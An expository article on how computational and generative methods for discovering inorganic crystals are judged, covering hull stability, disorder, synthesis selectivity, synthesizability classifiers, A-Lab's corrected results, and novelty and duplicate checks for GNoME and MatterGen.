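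The ideal-mixing shortcut is likely to overstate the temperature at which a crystal loses its order. For an alloy of equal parts gold and copper, *Computing binary alloy phase diagrams with explicit configurational and vibrational entropy* (2026) gives about 857 K with ideal mixing, but 731 K when the simulation samples the atomic arrangements properly. Atoms in a disordered crystal are still more likely to have some neighbours than others. This reduces the entropy, but the drop in energy more than compensates, so the real disordered crystal is more stable than a perfectly random one.

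Even the less demanding calculation takes a lot of computing for 384,870 compounds. Jakob and colleagues suggest using their classifier to separate compounds for which an ordinary hull is probably good enough from those that need a free-energy calculation. This would help less with GNoME than with most databases, because the classifier flags about four fifths of GNoME's compounds for the free-energy calculation.

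### Building chemical rules into generators

Valence rules can screen out implausible formulas such as TbSmF₃₀. *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes CrysVCD, a system developed mainly at MIT that applies these rules before generating any structure. A language model writes a formula as a list of ions with common charges, and the program keeps only formulas whose charges balance. A diffusion model then arranges the atoms. Writing the formula takes four or five steps and arranging the atoms takes about 1,000, so rejecting a bad formula early saves a lot of computation.

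With this rule alone, the crystals tended to have lower energies than those from DiffCSP, the generator CrysVCD uses for its second stage. The team then trained the system further on its own output, labelled as stable or unstable by a machine-learned potential. After this training, 85 per cent of the crystals were less than 100 meV per atom above the hull, and the share that held together under small vibrations rose from 49 to 68 per cent. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) reports a similar figure, nearly 70 per cent, for the version published in August 2026. The same potential produced both the training labels and the vibration results, so the vibration results are not an independent check.

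The valence rule would reject TbSmF₃₀ but accept TbSmSeO₂, in which the +6 charge of the two metals balances the −6 charge of the selenium and two oxygens. CrysVCD would then give each metal its own site, because its second stage produces only ordered crystals.

*Dis-GEN*, trained on the ICSD, generates crystals in which elements can share sites, so it could in principle propose TbSmSeO₂ as the mixture a chemist would expect. Screening such proposals is harder, because each one would need a free-energy estimate, or at least a set of ordered approximations, before anyone could place it on a hull.

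## Whether a compound predicted to be stable can be made

Even if the energies were accurate, the hull was complete and the calculation allowed for disorder, a chemist could still fail to make a compound on the hull or succeed in making one above it. The value of stability as a guide to synthesis depends on how common these exceptions are.

### Distances of known compounds from the hull

Sun, Dacek and colleagues (2016), in *The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability*, measured how far known crystals lie from the hull. They took the ICSD as it stood in 2012 and removed duplicates and entries that DFT describes badly, such as disordered crystals. That left 29,902 phases with energies in the Materials Project, of which 50.5 per cent lay above the hull. The median distance among these metastable phases was 15 meV per atom, and 90 per cent were within 67 meV per atom.

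The 67 meV figure depends on a rough correction. When the team inspected the highest-energy entries by hand, many turned out to be hypothetical structures or models of defects rather than observed crystals. The team therefore left the highest-energy fifth of the metastable phases out of its statistics. If all the omitted entries had been real, the 67 meV limit would cover about 72 per cent of metastable phases.

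The hull is also a better guide than it seems from the finding that half of known phases lie above it. Many compositions crystallise in several structures, and normally only one structure per composition can be on the hull. *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* (2018) counts compositions instead of structures and finds about 34 per cent of them metastable.

The usual distance above the hull also varies with chemistry. For metastable nitrides, Sun and colleagues found a median of 63 meV per atom and a 90th percentile of 195. They attribute these large distances to strong bonds that hold atoms in unfavourable arrangements. A cutoff of 100 meV per atom, generous for most compounds, would discard more than a tenth of these nitrides. Metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms, are a more extreme case. In *Predicting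 the Thermodynamic Limits of Metal–Organic Framework Metastability*, Dallmann, Saha and Rosen (2026) built hulls for more than 20,000 frameworks and related compounds. Their results support an older hypothesis that all such frameworks are metastable, because permanent pores raise a crystal's energy. If it is correct, a search that kept only crystals on the hull would reject every metal–organic framework.

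To find out whether a low energy is enough for a compound to be makeable, Sun and colleagues generated hypothetical forms of simple metal oxides by swapping elements in known structures. The hypothetical forms were most often around 150 meV per atom above the most stable form, while 90 per cent of the observed metastable forms were within 94 meV. But many of the hypothetical forms had energies as low as the observed ones. The team looked closely at five oxides, including zinc oxide, titanium dioxide and iron oxide (Fe₂O₃), which chemists and geologists have studied so thoroughly that the team thinks the low-energy forms that have not been observed probably cannot be made. Vibrational instability does not explain all of these absences, since three of the six low-energy candidates for Fe₂O₃ passed a computed vibration test.

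Sun and colleagues propose that a metastable crystal usually forms under conditions that make it the most stable phase, then persists when they change. Diamond, for example, is stable at high pressure and survives when the pressure falls. A temperature of about 1,000 K, a pressure of about 10 gigapascals or a particle size of about 10 nanometres can each change the relative stability of two phases by roughly 100 meV per atom, which is similar to the observed range of metastability. If this explanation is right, a crystal 20 meV per atom above the hull may be impossible to make because no conditions make it the most stable phase, while one at 90 meV may need only a hot furnace and rapid cooling. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some crystals may form without ever being the most stable phase.

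*Thermodynamic limit for synthesis of metastable inorganic materials* (2018) proposes that a laboratory is highly unlikely to make a crystal with more energy than the same atoms would have in a disordered, glass-like solid. This energy limit agreed with what chemists know about more than 700 crystal forms in 41 systems, and it varied strongly between chemistries. Researchers can use it to rule out crystals above the limit, but a crystal below it may still be impossible to make.

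### Why a reaction misses a stable target

In a typical solid-state synthesis, a chemist mixes powders called precursors and heats them for hours. The energy above hull compares the target with its decomposition products, but the reaction starts from the precursors, which usually have a much higher energy than either. The atoms can so lower their energy by forming many different phases besides the target.

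Reactions tend to begin where grains of two different phases touch, so the first product often contains only some of the target's elements. Once a layer of another compound separates the precursors, atoms have to diffuse through it, which can take longer than the experiment lasts. A new crystal also has to start as a tiny cluster, a step called nucleation, and forming the cluster's surface takes energy. A phase with a low surface energy can therefore appear before a more stable one. *Understanding crystallization pathways leading to manganese oxide polymorph formation* notes that well-formed metastable crystals often precede the equilibrium phase, and that small changes in the conditions can change the reaction pathway.

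A competing compound that forms early also uses up energy that would have driven the formation of the target. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from the robotic laboratory A-Lab, where the target was the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. Some precursors first formed FePO₄ and Ca₃(PO₄)₂, whose reaction to form the target would release only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive it well. Other precursors formed CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ instead, which left 77 meV per atom for the last step. The yield rose by about 70 per cent, although the target's energy above hull was the same in both cases.

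### Measuring the selectivity of a recipe

A recipe is thermodynamically selective if the precursors favour the target over competing products. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, calculate a selectivity score:

Γ = 0.16 ΔG + 0.56 C₁ + 0.28 C₂

ΔG is the change in free energy when the precursors form the target, and is negative if the reaction releases energy. C₁, the primary competition, is the extra energy the precursors would release by forming the most favourable competing product instead. C₂, the secondary competition, measures how strongly the finished target tends to react with leftover precursors. All terms are in meV per atom, and a lower score means a more selective recipe. The team chose the weights so that recipes chemists had used would score close to the best available ones.

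Two lanthanum oxides show how much the score can differ between compounds at almost the same distance from the hull.

| | LaNb₃O₉ | LaGaO₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull (meV per atom) | 31 | 33 |
| Primary competition, C₁ (meV per atom) | 115 | 57 |
| Secondary competition, C₂ (meV per atom) | 186 | 55 |
| Selectivity score, Γ (meV per atom) | 102 | 40 |
| Reported synthesis temperature (K) | 1,273 | 723 |

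The precursors for LaNb₃O₉ are La₂O₃ and Nb₂O₅, which release far more energy when they form LaNbO₄ instead. Any LaNb₃O₉ that forms can react with leftover La₂O₃ to make more LaNbO₄. The formula implies that forming LaNb₃O₉ releases about 90 meV per atom and forming LaGaO₃ only about 45, so the LaNb₃O₉ reaction is less selective despite its stronger driving force. Heating brings LaNb₃O₉ closer to the hull and moves LaGaO₃ further away. At the reported temperatures, LaNb₃O₉ is more stable than LaGaO₃ but still harder to make selectively.

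Chemists have made both compounds, so a poor score does not rule out synthesis. To see which scores are normal, Schlesinger and colleagues applied the formula to 2,495 published recipes for oxides of two metals, and 92 per cent scored below 100 meV per atom. As a rough guide, they consider a compound unlikely to be made if its best recipe's score or its energy above hull is more than 100 meV per atom. Chemists mostly publish their successes, so the data do not show how many failed recipes would have scored below 100.

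The team then generated 2,673 new oxides with Chemeleon, the predecessor of Chemeleon2, and estimated their energies with the CHGNet potential. Of these, 1,057 (40 per cent) were within 100 meV per atom of the hull, but only 427 (16 per cent) also had a recipe with a selectivity score below 100.

Both shares are probably too high. In a sample of 100 crystals, CHGNet's energies averaged about 25 to 35 meV per atom lower than DFT's, and the team had picked the combinations of elements with the most low-energy candidates. But the calculation covered only recipes with at most two solid precursors and no solid by-products, so it may have missed good recipes for some of the rejected compounds. It also left out diffusion and nucleation, which can make a selective recipe fail.

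### Classifiers trained on past successes

A synthesizability classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates from a compound's formula or crystal structure whether a laboratory could make it by any method. Schlesinger and colleagues ran four published classifiers on the same oxides.

| Classifier | Input | Share of all 2,673 oxides called synthesizable (%) | Share of the 1,057 within 100 meV per atom of the hull (%) |
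|---|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | formula | 77 | 89 |
| SynCoTrain | structure | 72 | 77 |
| PU-CGCNN | structure | 50 | 58 |
| SynthNN | formula | 14 | 23 |

All four methods made the same prediction for only about 14 per cent of the oxides, split evenly between synthesizable and not synthesizable. Making any of the 679 oxides more than 200 meV per atom above the hull would be exceptional, yet PU-CGCNN classified 39 per cent of them as synthesizable, PU-CGNF 56 per cent and SynCoTrain 66 per cent.

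The classifiers' main weakness is a lack of negative examples. A compound may be missing from the ICSD because it cannot exist, because chemists tried and failed to make it, or because nobody has tried. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad, 2025) describes the available data as having many confirmed positives and virtually no confirmed negatives.

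Developers use positive-unlabelled learning to train a classifier without confirmed failures. In a common version, the program draws a sample of compounds that nobody has reported making and treats them as failures. It trains a classifier to distinguish them from known compounds, then scores the remaining unreported ones. After many rounds with different samples, it combines each compound's scores into a final score. A compound gets a low score if it looks unlike the ones chemists have made.

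This procedure also makes the classifiers hard to test. Their developers report that they correctly identify about 80 to 90 per cent of known compounds as synthesizable, but a classifier that labelled every compound synthesizable would score 100 per cent, so these figures don't show whether the classifiers can reject compounds that can't be made. Schlesinger and colleagues tried a fifth classifier, TSDNN, which labelled 98 per cent of the generated oxides synthesizable.

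The score is therefore a second proxy objective, because it measures resemblance to the published record, which depends on what chemists chose to attempt as well as on what is possible. The label can also shift greatly for reasons other than how hard compounds are to make. Of the Materials Project entries that Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues dated between 2011 and August 2018, 49.8 per cent had an experimental record, compared with 1.02 per cent of those from 2019 to 2025. The researchers point to a growing reliance on computed predictions and a shift towards more complex compounds.

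Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues trained a classifier, SyntheFormer, on the older entries and tested it on the newer ones. Given one compound with an experimental record and one without, it ranked the recorded one higher 73.5 per cent of the time. It also gave high scores to two compounds, Y₆Fe(SiS₇)₂ and BaYb₂F₈, that had no experimental record in its data but that chemists later reported making. Both are successes, but two cases are too few to show how often a high score is right. SyntheFormer gave low scores to many stable compounds that nobody has made. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that stability is not enough for a compound to be makeable, though chemists may not have tried to make some of these compounds.

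Schlesinger and colleagues avoid the lack of negative examples by comparing classifiers with thermodynamics, but a classifier that correctly recognised that an unusual compound far above the hull can be made would look worse on their test. SynthNN did best on this test. They suggest this may be because its developers trained it on artificially generated formulas, many of them unrealistic, instead of the more plausible hypothetical compounds in databases. They conclude that current classifiers probably offer no more than a direct calculation of stability and selectivity, and that only attempts at synthesis can validate the classifiers. The direct calculation takes hours per compound with DFT, or minutes with a machine-learned potential, while an experiment takes days.

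### What the 736 GNoME matches show

The most frequently cited experimental support for GNoME is a count of compounds that other people made. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that outside laboratories had independently created 736 of the new structures in concurrent work. The number comes from the ICSD search described earlier, in which only 184 of the 736 were new since the project began. The other 552 must have been in the experimental record already, so "concurrent" describes them poorly.

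The older matches are still useful evidence, because GNoME's search excluded compositions already in its starting databases and so found these compounds without starting from them. Together, the 736 matches show that the method can find real crystals with the right structure, and that at least some of the list is credible.

The count does not give a success rate, because the ICSD records successful syntheses and omits failed ones. The matches make up about one in 500 of the 381,000 stable structures, but chemists have never tried to make most of the rest. The matches are also a biased sample. Chemists tend to attempt compounds they expect to be able to make, often close relatives of known ones, and GNoME's replacement rules are best at proposing these same compounds.

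### A-Lab's claims and their correction

Researchers at A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, chose a list of targets and reported both failures and successes, which provides the number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate. They began with Materials Project compounds that had no ICSD record and lay on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. They then removed compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements, unusual charges or a tendency to react with air. From the 146 that remained, they picked those with readily available precursors.

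Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software identified the phases in each product by fitting the measured pattern with patterns calculated from known and predicted structures. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program chose new precursors.

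The paper first appeared in late 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). It reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent.

Robert Palgrave, the chemist who criticised GNoME's H₂O₁₁, soon questioned the X-ray analysis. He joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to re-examine 43 compounds, two of them made with human help. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the 43 was new. It found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and several problems with some.

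| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, shows how they reached these verdicts. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, which should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. The edge of the measured unit cell is 4.203 ångströms long, compared with 4.214 for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. That is almost exactly the length expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide, a solid solution chemists have studied for years.

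X-ray diffraction cannot always show whether a predicted compound has been made. A-Lab reported five lead–antimony oxides whose disordered versions chemists had described in 1985 and 1986. In one of the five, tin and antimony are predicted to occupy separate sites, but they scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered crystals give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers should not claim a new compound when a known one explains the data equally well. This standard puts the burden of proof on the discoverer, but it does not prove that the sample was disordered.

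The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not present their fits as definitive. But other checks also cast doubt on the compounds' novelty. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic search that found a close geometric match in the ICSD for each of the 43 compounds. Yamazaki and colleagues' program found disordered parents for 21 of 35 compounds.

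Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had responded to Palgrave's early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder posted additional data to support the syntheses and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying they had meant only that the compounds were new to A-Lab's software, and that chemists might already have known them. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team dropped one further compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data. The corrected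 result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent.

The correction withdraws the novelty claim but keeps most of the claim about synthesis. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, reasoning that DFT databases can represent only ordered structures. Such a sample shows that the composition and basic structure can be made, but it does not confirm that the ordered crystal whose energy put the target near the hull was made. Many samples also contained prominent by-products.

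The team diagnosed each of the 17 clear failures. Eleven involved slow reactions, with at least one step that released less than 50 meV per atom. Regrinding and hotter furnaces later produced two of these targets, including Mg₃NiO₄. One target failed because a precursor evaporated, another because the sample melted and formed a glass, and a third because it was metastable and its stable competitors formed instead. The team attributes the other three failures to errors in the computed energies. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for instance, produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull. If DFT gave LaMnO₃ a realistic energy, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be on the hull. Another of the three, YbMoO₄, probably looked stable only because of the Materials Project's faulty ytterbium energies.

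Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a target's decomposition energy and whether A-Lab made it. They had already excluded everything more than 10 meV per atom above the hull, so the result does not show that stability is irrelevant. It does suggest that decomposition energy is little help in choosing among compounds that pass a strict cutoff. The choice of recipe had a visible effect, since only 30 per cent of the 353 recipes produced their targets.

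The 63 per cent rate probably overstates the chances for a typical entry on GNoME's list. A-Lab's targets were mostly oxides and phosphates chosen for convenience, and the corrected paper acknowledges earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them, so some were already known to be achievable. However, a chemist with more time and a wider choice of precursors might have made some of the 17 that failed. The rate also depends on what counts as success. In the arc-melting experiments described earlier, Di Gianluca and colleagues obtained an ordered crystal of the right composition for only 8 of their 34 targets.

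## How automatic novelty checks pass known compounds

The A-Lab team's correction narrowed the meaning of "novel" to "new to the software". The word has a similar meaning in most computer searches, where a crystal counts as new if a program finds no match for it in a chosen list of crystals.

### How the comparison works

The usual tool is StructureMatcher, a routine in the free software library pymatgen. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* explains that the routine first compares the compositions of two crystals. If they differ, it reports no match and stops. If they agree, it reduces each crystal to its smallest repeating cell and tries to lay one on top of the other.

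The fit can be loose. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, give the default limits: cell edges may differ by 20 per cent, angles by 5 degrees, and matching atoms by a distance of up to

0.3 × (V/N)^(1/3)

where V is the cell's volume and N is the number of atoms in it. For TbSmSeO₂, with five atoms in 92 cubic ångströms, the limit is about 0.8 ångströms, or roughly a third of the length of a bond between a rare earth and oxygen.

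Comparing formulas first saves a lot of computing. *MC3D* (2025), which describes a database of experimentally known compounds, sorts crystals by formula and then by space group before comparing their atoms. The strict symmetry step misses some duplicates, but its developers accept this because relaxation should make them easier to recognise later.

In practice, a compound's formula usually determines the result. *Continuous SUN* scored seven generators twice, once with StructureMatcher and once by composition alone. The two uniqueness scores differed by less than 12 percentage points for every generator, and the novelty scores followed the same pattern. GNoME's search had already excluded known compositions, so such a matcher would have rejected almost nothing.

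The result of a novelty check also depends on which database it uses, and the databases overlap and contain duplicates. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025), which merges several computed databases, found 50,580 entries shared between Alexandria and the Materials Project, and about 4,700 duplicates within the Materials Project.

### What slips through

The easiest way to pass the check is to swap an element. Zinc oxide and gallium nitride can have the same crystal structure, but StructureMatcher correctly treats them as different, because they are different compounds with different uses. The same rule works poorly when the swapped elements are nearly interchangeable, as terbium and samarium are.

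The number of such swaps grows quickly. Suppose a structure type has three kinds of rare-earth site, which supply one, two and three atoms to each formula unit, and that any of 15 rare earths fits any site. Putting a different element on each kind of site gives

15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730

ordered compounds. Each has its own formula, so all of them pass unless the list already contains that exact composition. (If the three kinds of site supplied equal numbers of atoms, there would be only 455 formulas, with six arrangements each.) A chemist who made these compounds in a furnace would probably get a single disordered family.

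*Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* (Anosova, 2026) shows nine entries in GNoME's list with identical numbers for the cell and every atomic position. Each has 20 atoms of rare earths or yttrium, six of cadmium and two of ruthenium. Only the mix within the 20 atoms differs, as in Tb₆Ho₁₄Cd₆Ru₂ and Tb₅YHo₁₄Cd₆Ru₂, so a formula check counts the entries as nine compounds.

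A small distortion can also make the matcher miss a known compound. The matcher's tolerances allow for a cell stretched by a few per cent. But if every second atom in a row moves very slightly, the smallest repeating cell doubles in size, and the matcher may find no match. In *SymADiT*, Karmush, Brandenburg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that anyone can produce a "novel" structure by disturbing a known one enough. Relaxing the crystal before the comparison often removes the distortion, but some benchmarks skip that step.

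Because matching allows tolerances, crystal A can match B, and B can match C, while A does not match C. A generator's uniqueness score therefore depends on the order in which the program reads the crystals. The effect seems harmless. *Continuous SUN* reports that shuffling 10,000 crystals from an early generator, CDVAE, only moved the score between 99.40 and 99.47 per cent.

A reordered solid solution is harder to detect because it can differ from the recorded compound in formula, symmetry and cell size at once. The best-documented example is the compound that Zeni and colleagues made to demonstrate MatterGen.

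### The case of TaCr₂O₆

MatterGen generated TaCr₂O₆ as an ordered crystal, with tantalum and chromium on separate sites. Zeni and colleagues' novelty check used a reference set that included ICSD structures. Heating chromium metal with tantalum oxide gave a product in which the two metals shared sites. The team reported the product as a disordered version of the prediction, Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was already known. Massard and colleagues had reported Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ in 1971, and Astrov and colleagues solved its structure in 1972. The compound and Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ both have the structure of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide. Their unit cells differ by less than 0.1 per cent along one axis and 0.6 per cent along another. Their oxygen positions agree to within measurement uncertainty after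 a quarter turn of one crystal, although they appear different before it.

The 1972 structure was in MatterGen's reference set. The training data also contained three ordered models of the same composition, written as TaCrO₄. Juelsholt attributes the missed match to the difficulty of recognising the same structure when it is described with different unit cells. A simpler possible explanation is that TaCr₂O₆ has two chromium atoms for each tantalum and TaCrO₄ has one, so a standard matcher would have rejected the pair on their formulas without comparing the structures.

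Juelsholt then refitted the team's published X-ray pattern, starting from the 1972 structure and allowing for some leftover chromium oxide. The usual measure of misfit, χ², fell from 3.6 to 1.5, where 1 is ideal. The two fits imply different contents for the sample.

| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of metal sites holding tantalum | 33% | 43% |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
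| χ² | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The disagreement comes from how the fits model atomic vibration. Vibration and replacing a heavy atom with a light one both weaken the diffraction peaks, so an error in one can produce an error in the other. The original fit set the vibration to zero, which is physically impossible.

A rough check supports the new fit. If the starting mixture had two chromium atoms for each tantalum and nothing evaporated, an impurity of 10 per cent would leave tantalum on about 40 per cent of the metal sites. But Juelsholt's fit also needed a correction that depends on the instrument, which Zeni and colleagues did not describe. Juelsholt accepts that the new composition may also be wrong and suggests remeasuring the sample.

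Juelsholt calls the product "identical" to the 1971 compound in the abstract, which is too strong. Tantalum fills 43 per cent of the metal sites in the new fit, with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points, and 50 per cent in the 1971 compound. The evidence supports the weaker claim that both belong to one solid solution, which keeps the rutile structure from pure chromium oxide up to about 65 per cent tantalum. Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆, but it lies well inside that range.

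Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so the paper does not include their response. They had acknowledged part of the problem by describing their product as disordered and warning that some of MatterGen's iron oxides were probably ordered versions of disordered rock salts. One of these, Mn₅Fe₃O₈, has a cell 1.96 times as long as it is wide. If the ratio were exactly 2, its calculated diffraction pattern would match that of the disordered rock salt. Juelsholt found no known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions apart from the iron oxides, so this case does not show how common the error is.

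### How many generated crystals are substitutions

Negishi and Walsh used a broader measure, counting how many generated crystals a chemist could have reached by the old method of taking a known crystal, swapping its elements and letting the atoms settle.

In one study, researchers took 10,000 crystals from each of five generators, all trained on MP20, a standard set of small crystals from the Materials Project. They removed those with implausible charges, relaxed the rest with a machine-learned potential and kept the ones within 100 meV per atom of the hull. They counted a crystal as a duplicate if StructureMatcher matched it to one in the training set.

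For each remaining crystal G, the program looked for training crystals T with a similar arrangement of atoms, ignoring the elements. It made one list by comparing cell shapes and atomic positions and another by comparing symmetry. It then ranked the candidates by the cost of the swap:

cost = (1/N) Σ |s(Gᵢ) − s(Tᵢ)|

Here N is the number of atoms in the cell, Gᵢ and Tᵢ are the elements at matching sites, and s is an element's position in a sequence of 103 elements. The sequence places elements that often replace one another in the ICSD close together. Swapping palladium for platinum gives a value of 1. The program took the three candidates with the lowest values from each list, made the swaps, relaxed the resulting structures and compared them with G. If one matched, G counted as a substitution.

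The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It gives the share of crystals that would pass an ordinary novelty check, because they are not duplicates, and that substitution could not reproduce.

| Source | Duplicate (%) | Substitution (%) | Unmatched (%) | Unmatched share of "novel" crystals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5 | 60.6 | 18.9 | 24 |
| WyFormer | 26.6 | 59.7 | 13.7 | 19 |
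| Crystalite | 29.6 | 60.5 | 9.9 | 14 |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3 | 80.3 | 11.4 | 12 |
| DiffCSP++ | 28.7 | 63.0 | 8.3 | 12 |
| Known crystals held back from training | 5.4 | 88.4 | 6.2 | 7 |

Depending on the generator, 81 to 92 per cent of the crystals were duplicates or substitutions. Crystalite, which had the highest mSUN score on the LeMat-GenBench leaderboard in June 2026, did no better than the others. Chemeleon2's reward for novelty seems to have reduced copying, but mostly by replacing duplicates with substitutions.

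These figures look less bad beside the last row, which shows that 94 per cent of the known crystals the generators had never seen were also duplicates or substitutions, because chemists have long found new compounds by substitution. *Framework-Conditional Open Materials Generation* (2026) finds that about 18 per cent of MP20's crystals are exact copies of another crystal's framework with different elements. A generator that learns from such data and produces substitutions is reproducing a pattern in the data. The study does undermine the idea that older methods could not have found the generated crystals.

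The unmatched share is also an imperfect measure of originality. One unmatched MatterGen crystal was a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together. Older search programs make both kinds of change. Testing more than six candidates for each crystal might find more substitutions. Loose tolerances, however, create false matches. The overall pattern still held when Negishi and Walsh made the tolerances up to four times stricter.

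The unmatched crystals mostly had low symmetry. Every cubic crystal MatterGen generated had a match, as did about 99 per cent of the tetragonal and hexagonal ones. The training set covers less than 5 per cent of the possible ways to fill the sites of a cubic crystal with up to 20 atoms, so other patterns were available, though many may be physically impossible. Many of the unmatched crystals were oxides or fluorides that combined familiar local arrangements in unfamiliar ways.

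Negishi and Walsh did not compare how quickly the two approaches find good crystals, so a generator may still be the faster way to search the same space.

### Older methods, and stability against novelty

Other comparisons with simple methods also reflect poorly on generative models. Negishi and Walsh cite *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) among the studies suggesting that new compositions often have familiar structures. That fits the LeMat-GenBench results, where randomly filling known structure types nearly matched MatterGen's mSUN score.

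The same results show a trade-off between stability and novelty. Replacing ions in known compounds gave mostly metastable crystals but very few novel ones, and random filling did the opposite. Staying close to a known crystal is the safest way to propose a stable one, but the closer the proposed crystal is, the more likely it is to be on the list already.

Generators show a weaker version of this. Karmush and colleagues tested ten generators by running DFT on 500 crystals from each, all unique and absent from the training set. ADiT produced 103 stable crystals, more than any other generator, and MatterGen produced 41. But fewer than half of ADiT's unique crystals had passed the novelty check, compared with 92 per cent of MatterGen's. About 8.8 per cent of ADiT's whole output, including the rejected crystals, was stable, unique and novel, compared with 7.4 per cent of MatterGen's. If metastable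 crystals are also counted, the figures are 15 per cent for ADiT and 23 per cent for MatterGen. Karmush and colleagues suspect that ADiT's design keeps it close to its training data, which would explain both why so many of its crystals are stable and why so many repeat known ones.

The trade-off does not always hold. The generator OMatG produced 87 stable crystals out of 500 with 80 per cent novelty, a better combined result than either. Karmush and colleagues built their hull from the phases in two modest datasets, so all the stable counts are probably too high.

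### Duplicates in GNoME's list

The dispute over GNoME's novelty intensified in December 2025, when the Chemical & Engineering News article *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, 2025) reported calls to retract the GNoME paper. The calls came after Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's list.

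Widdowson and Kurlin (2021), in *Pointwise Distance Distributions for detecting near-duplicates in large materials databases*, compare crystals using a fingerprint built from the distances between each atom and its neighbours, rather than using unit cells. These distances do not depend on the choice of cell, and they change only slightly if the atoms move slightly. The method can compare nearly two million crystals in two hours on a modest desktop computer.

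Anosova, who works with Kurlin, divides the exact duplicates into 1,089 pairs of files with identical text, 43 groups of three and one group of four. The figure of 1,224 also counts every pair within the larger groups. Together, the pairs and groups contain 2,311 files, or 0.6 per cent of the list, and removing the extra copies would shorten it by 0.3 per cent. In another count, which ignores the elements and compares only the numbers in the files, 3,248 files exactly match at least one other.

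These errors hardly change GNoME's total, but they show poor checking. A simple comparison of text files would have found the identical entries. One duplicated entry also has pairs of sodium atoms in exactly the same place, which is impossible. Daniel Widdowson told Chawla that near-duplicates are to be expected from swapping elements, but exact ones are difficult to justify because relaxation should move the atoms differently for each set of elements.

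A larger claim, that more than 10 per cent of GNoME's stable crystals may be near-duplicates of existing ones, depends on how close two crystals must be to count as near-duplicates. In Anosova's figures, which use the group's own measure of distance, 0.6 per cent of GNoME's list is within 0.01 ångströms of an ICSD crystal and 3.4 per cent is within 0.03. For the Materials Project, the shares are 0.9 and 6.3 per cent.

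This measure also ignores which elements a compound contains. In one of Anosova's examples, it matches GNoME's LiScPdPt with HfInCu₂ from the ICSD to within 0.0001 ångströms. Both formulas fit the Heusler family, in which symmetry fixes the position of every atom and only the size of the cube can vary. With enough Heusler compounds, some will have cubes of almost the same size by chance. LiScPdPt is a different compound from HfInCu₂, although its structure was already known.

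Chawla's article also covered databases of measured crystals, including the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds more than 1.4 million organic and metal–organic structures. Kurlin's group had found 8,343 near-duplicates there, or 0.62 per cent of the database. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues objected on the database's behalf in *Duplicate Dilemma* (February 2026). They argued that a record of published experiments ought to contain repeats, since scientists measure the same compound at different temperatures, with better instruments or to check a result.

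Kurlin, in *Duplicate dilemma* (April 2026), replied that real measurements always differ at least slightly, so identical numbers suggest copying. In two pairs of entries, the files agreed almost to the last decimal place even though they listed different elements. One pair had samarium in one file and europium in the other, and the second pair had cadmium and nickel. Journals retracted one paper from each pair. Kurlin also rejects fixed tolerances, because a long enough chain of tiny changes can turn any crystal into any other.

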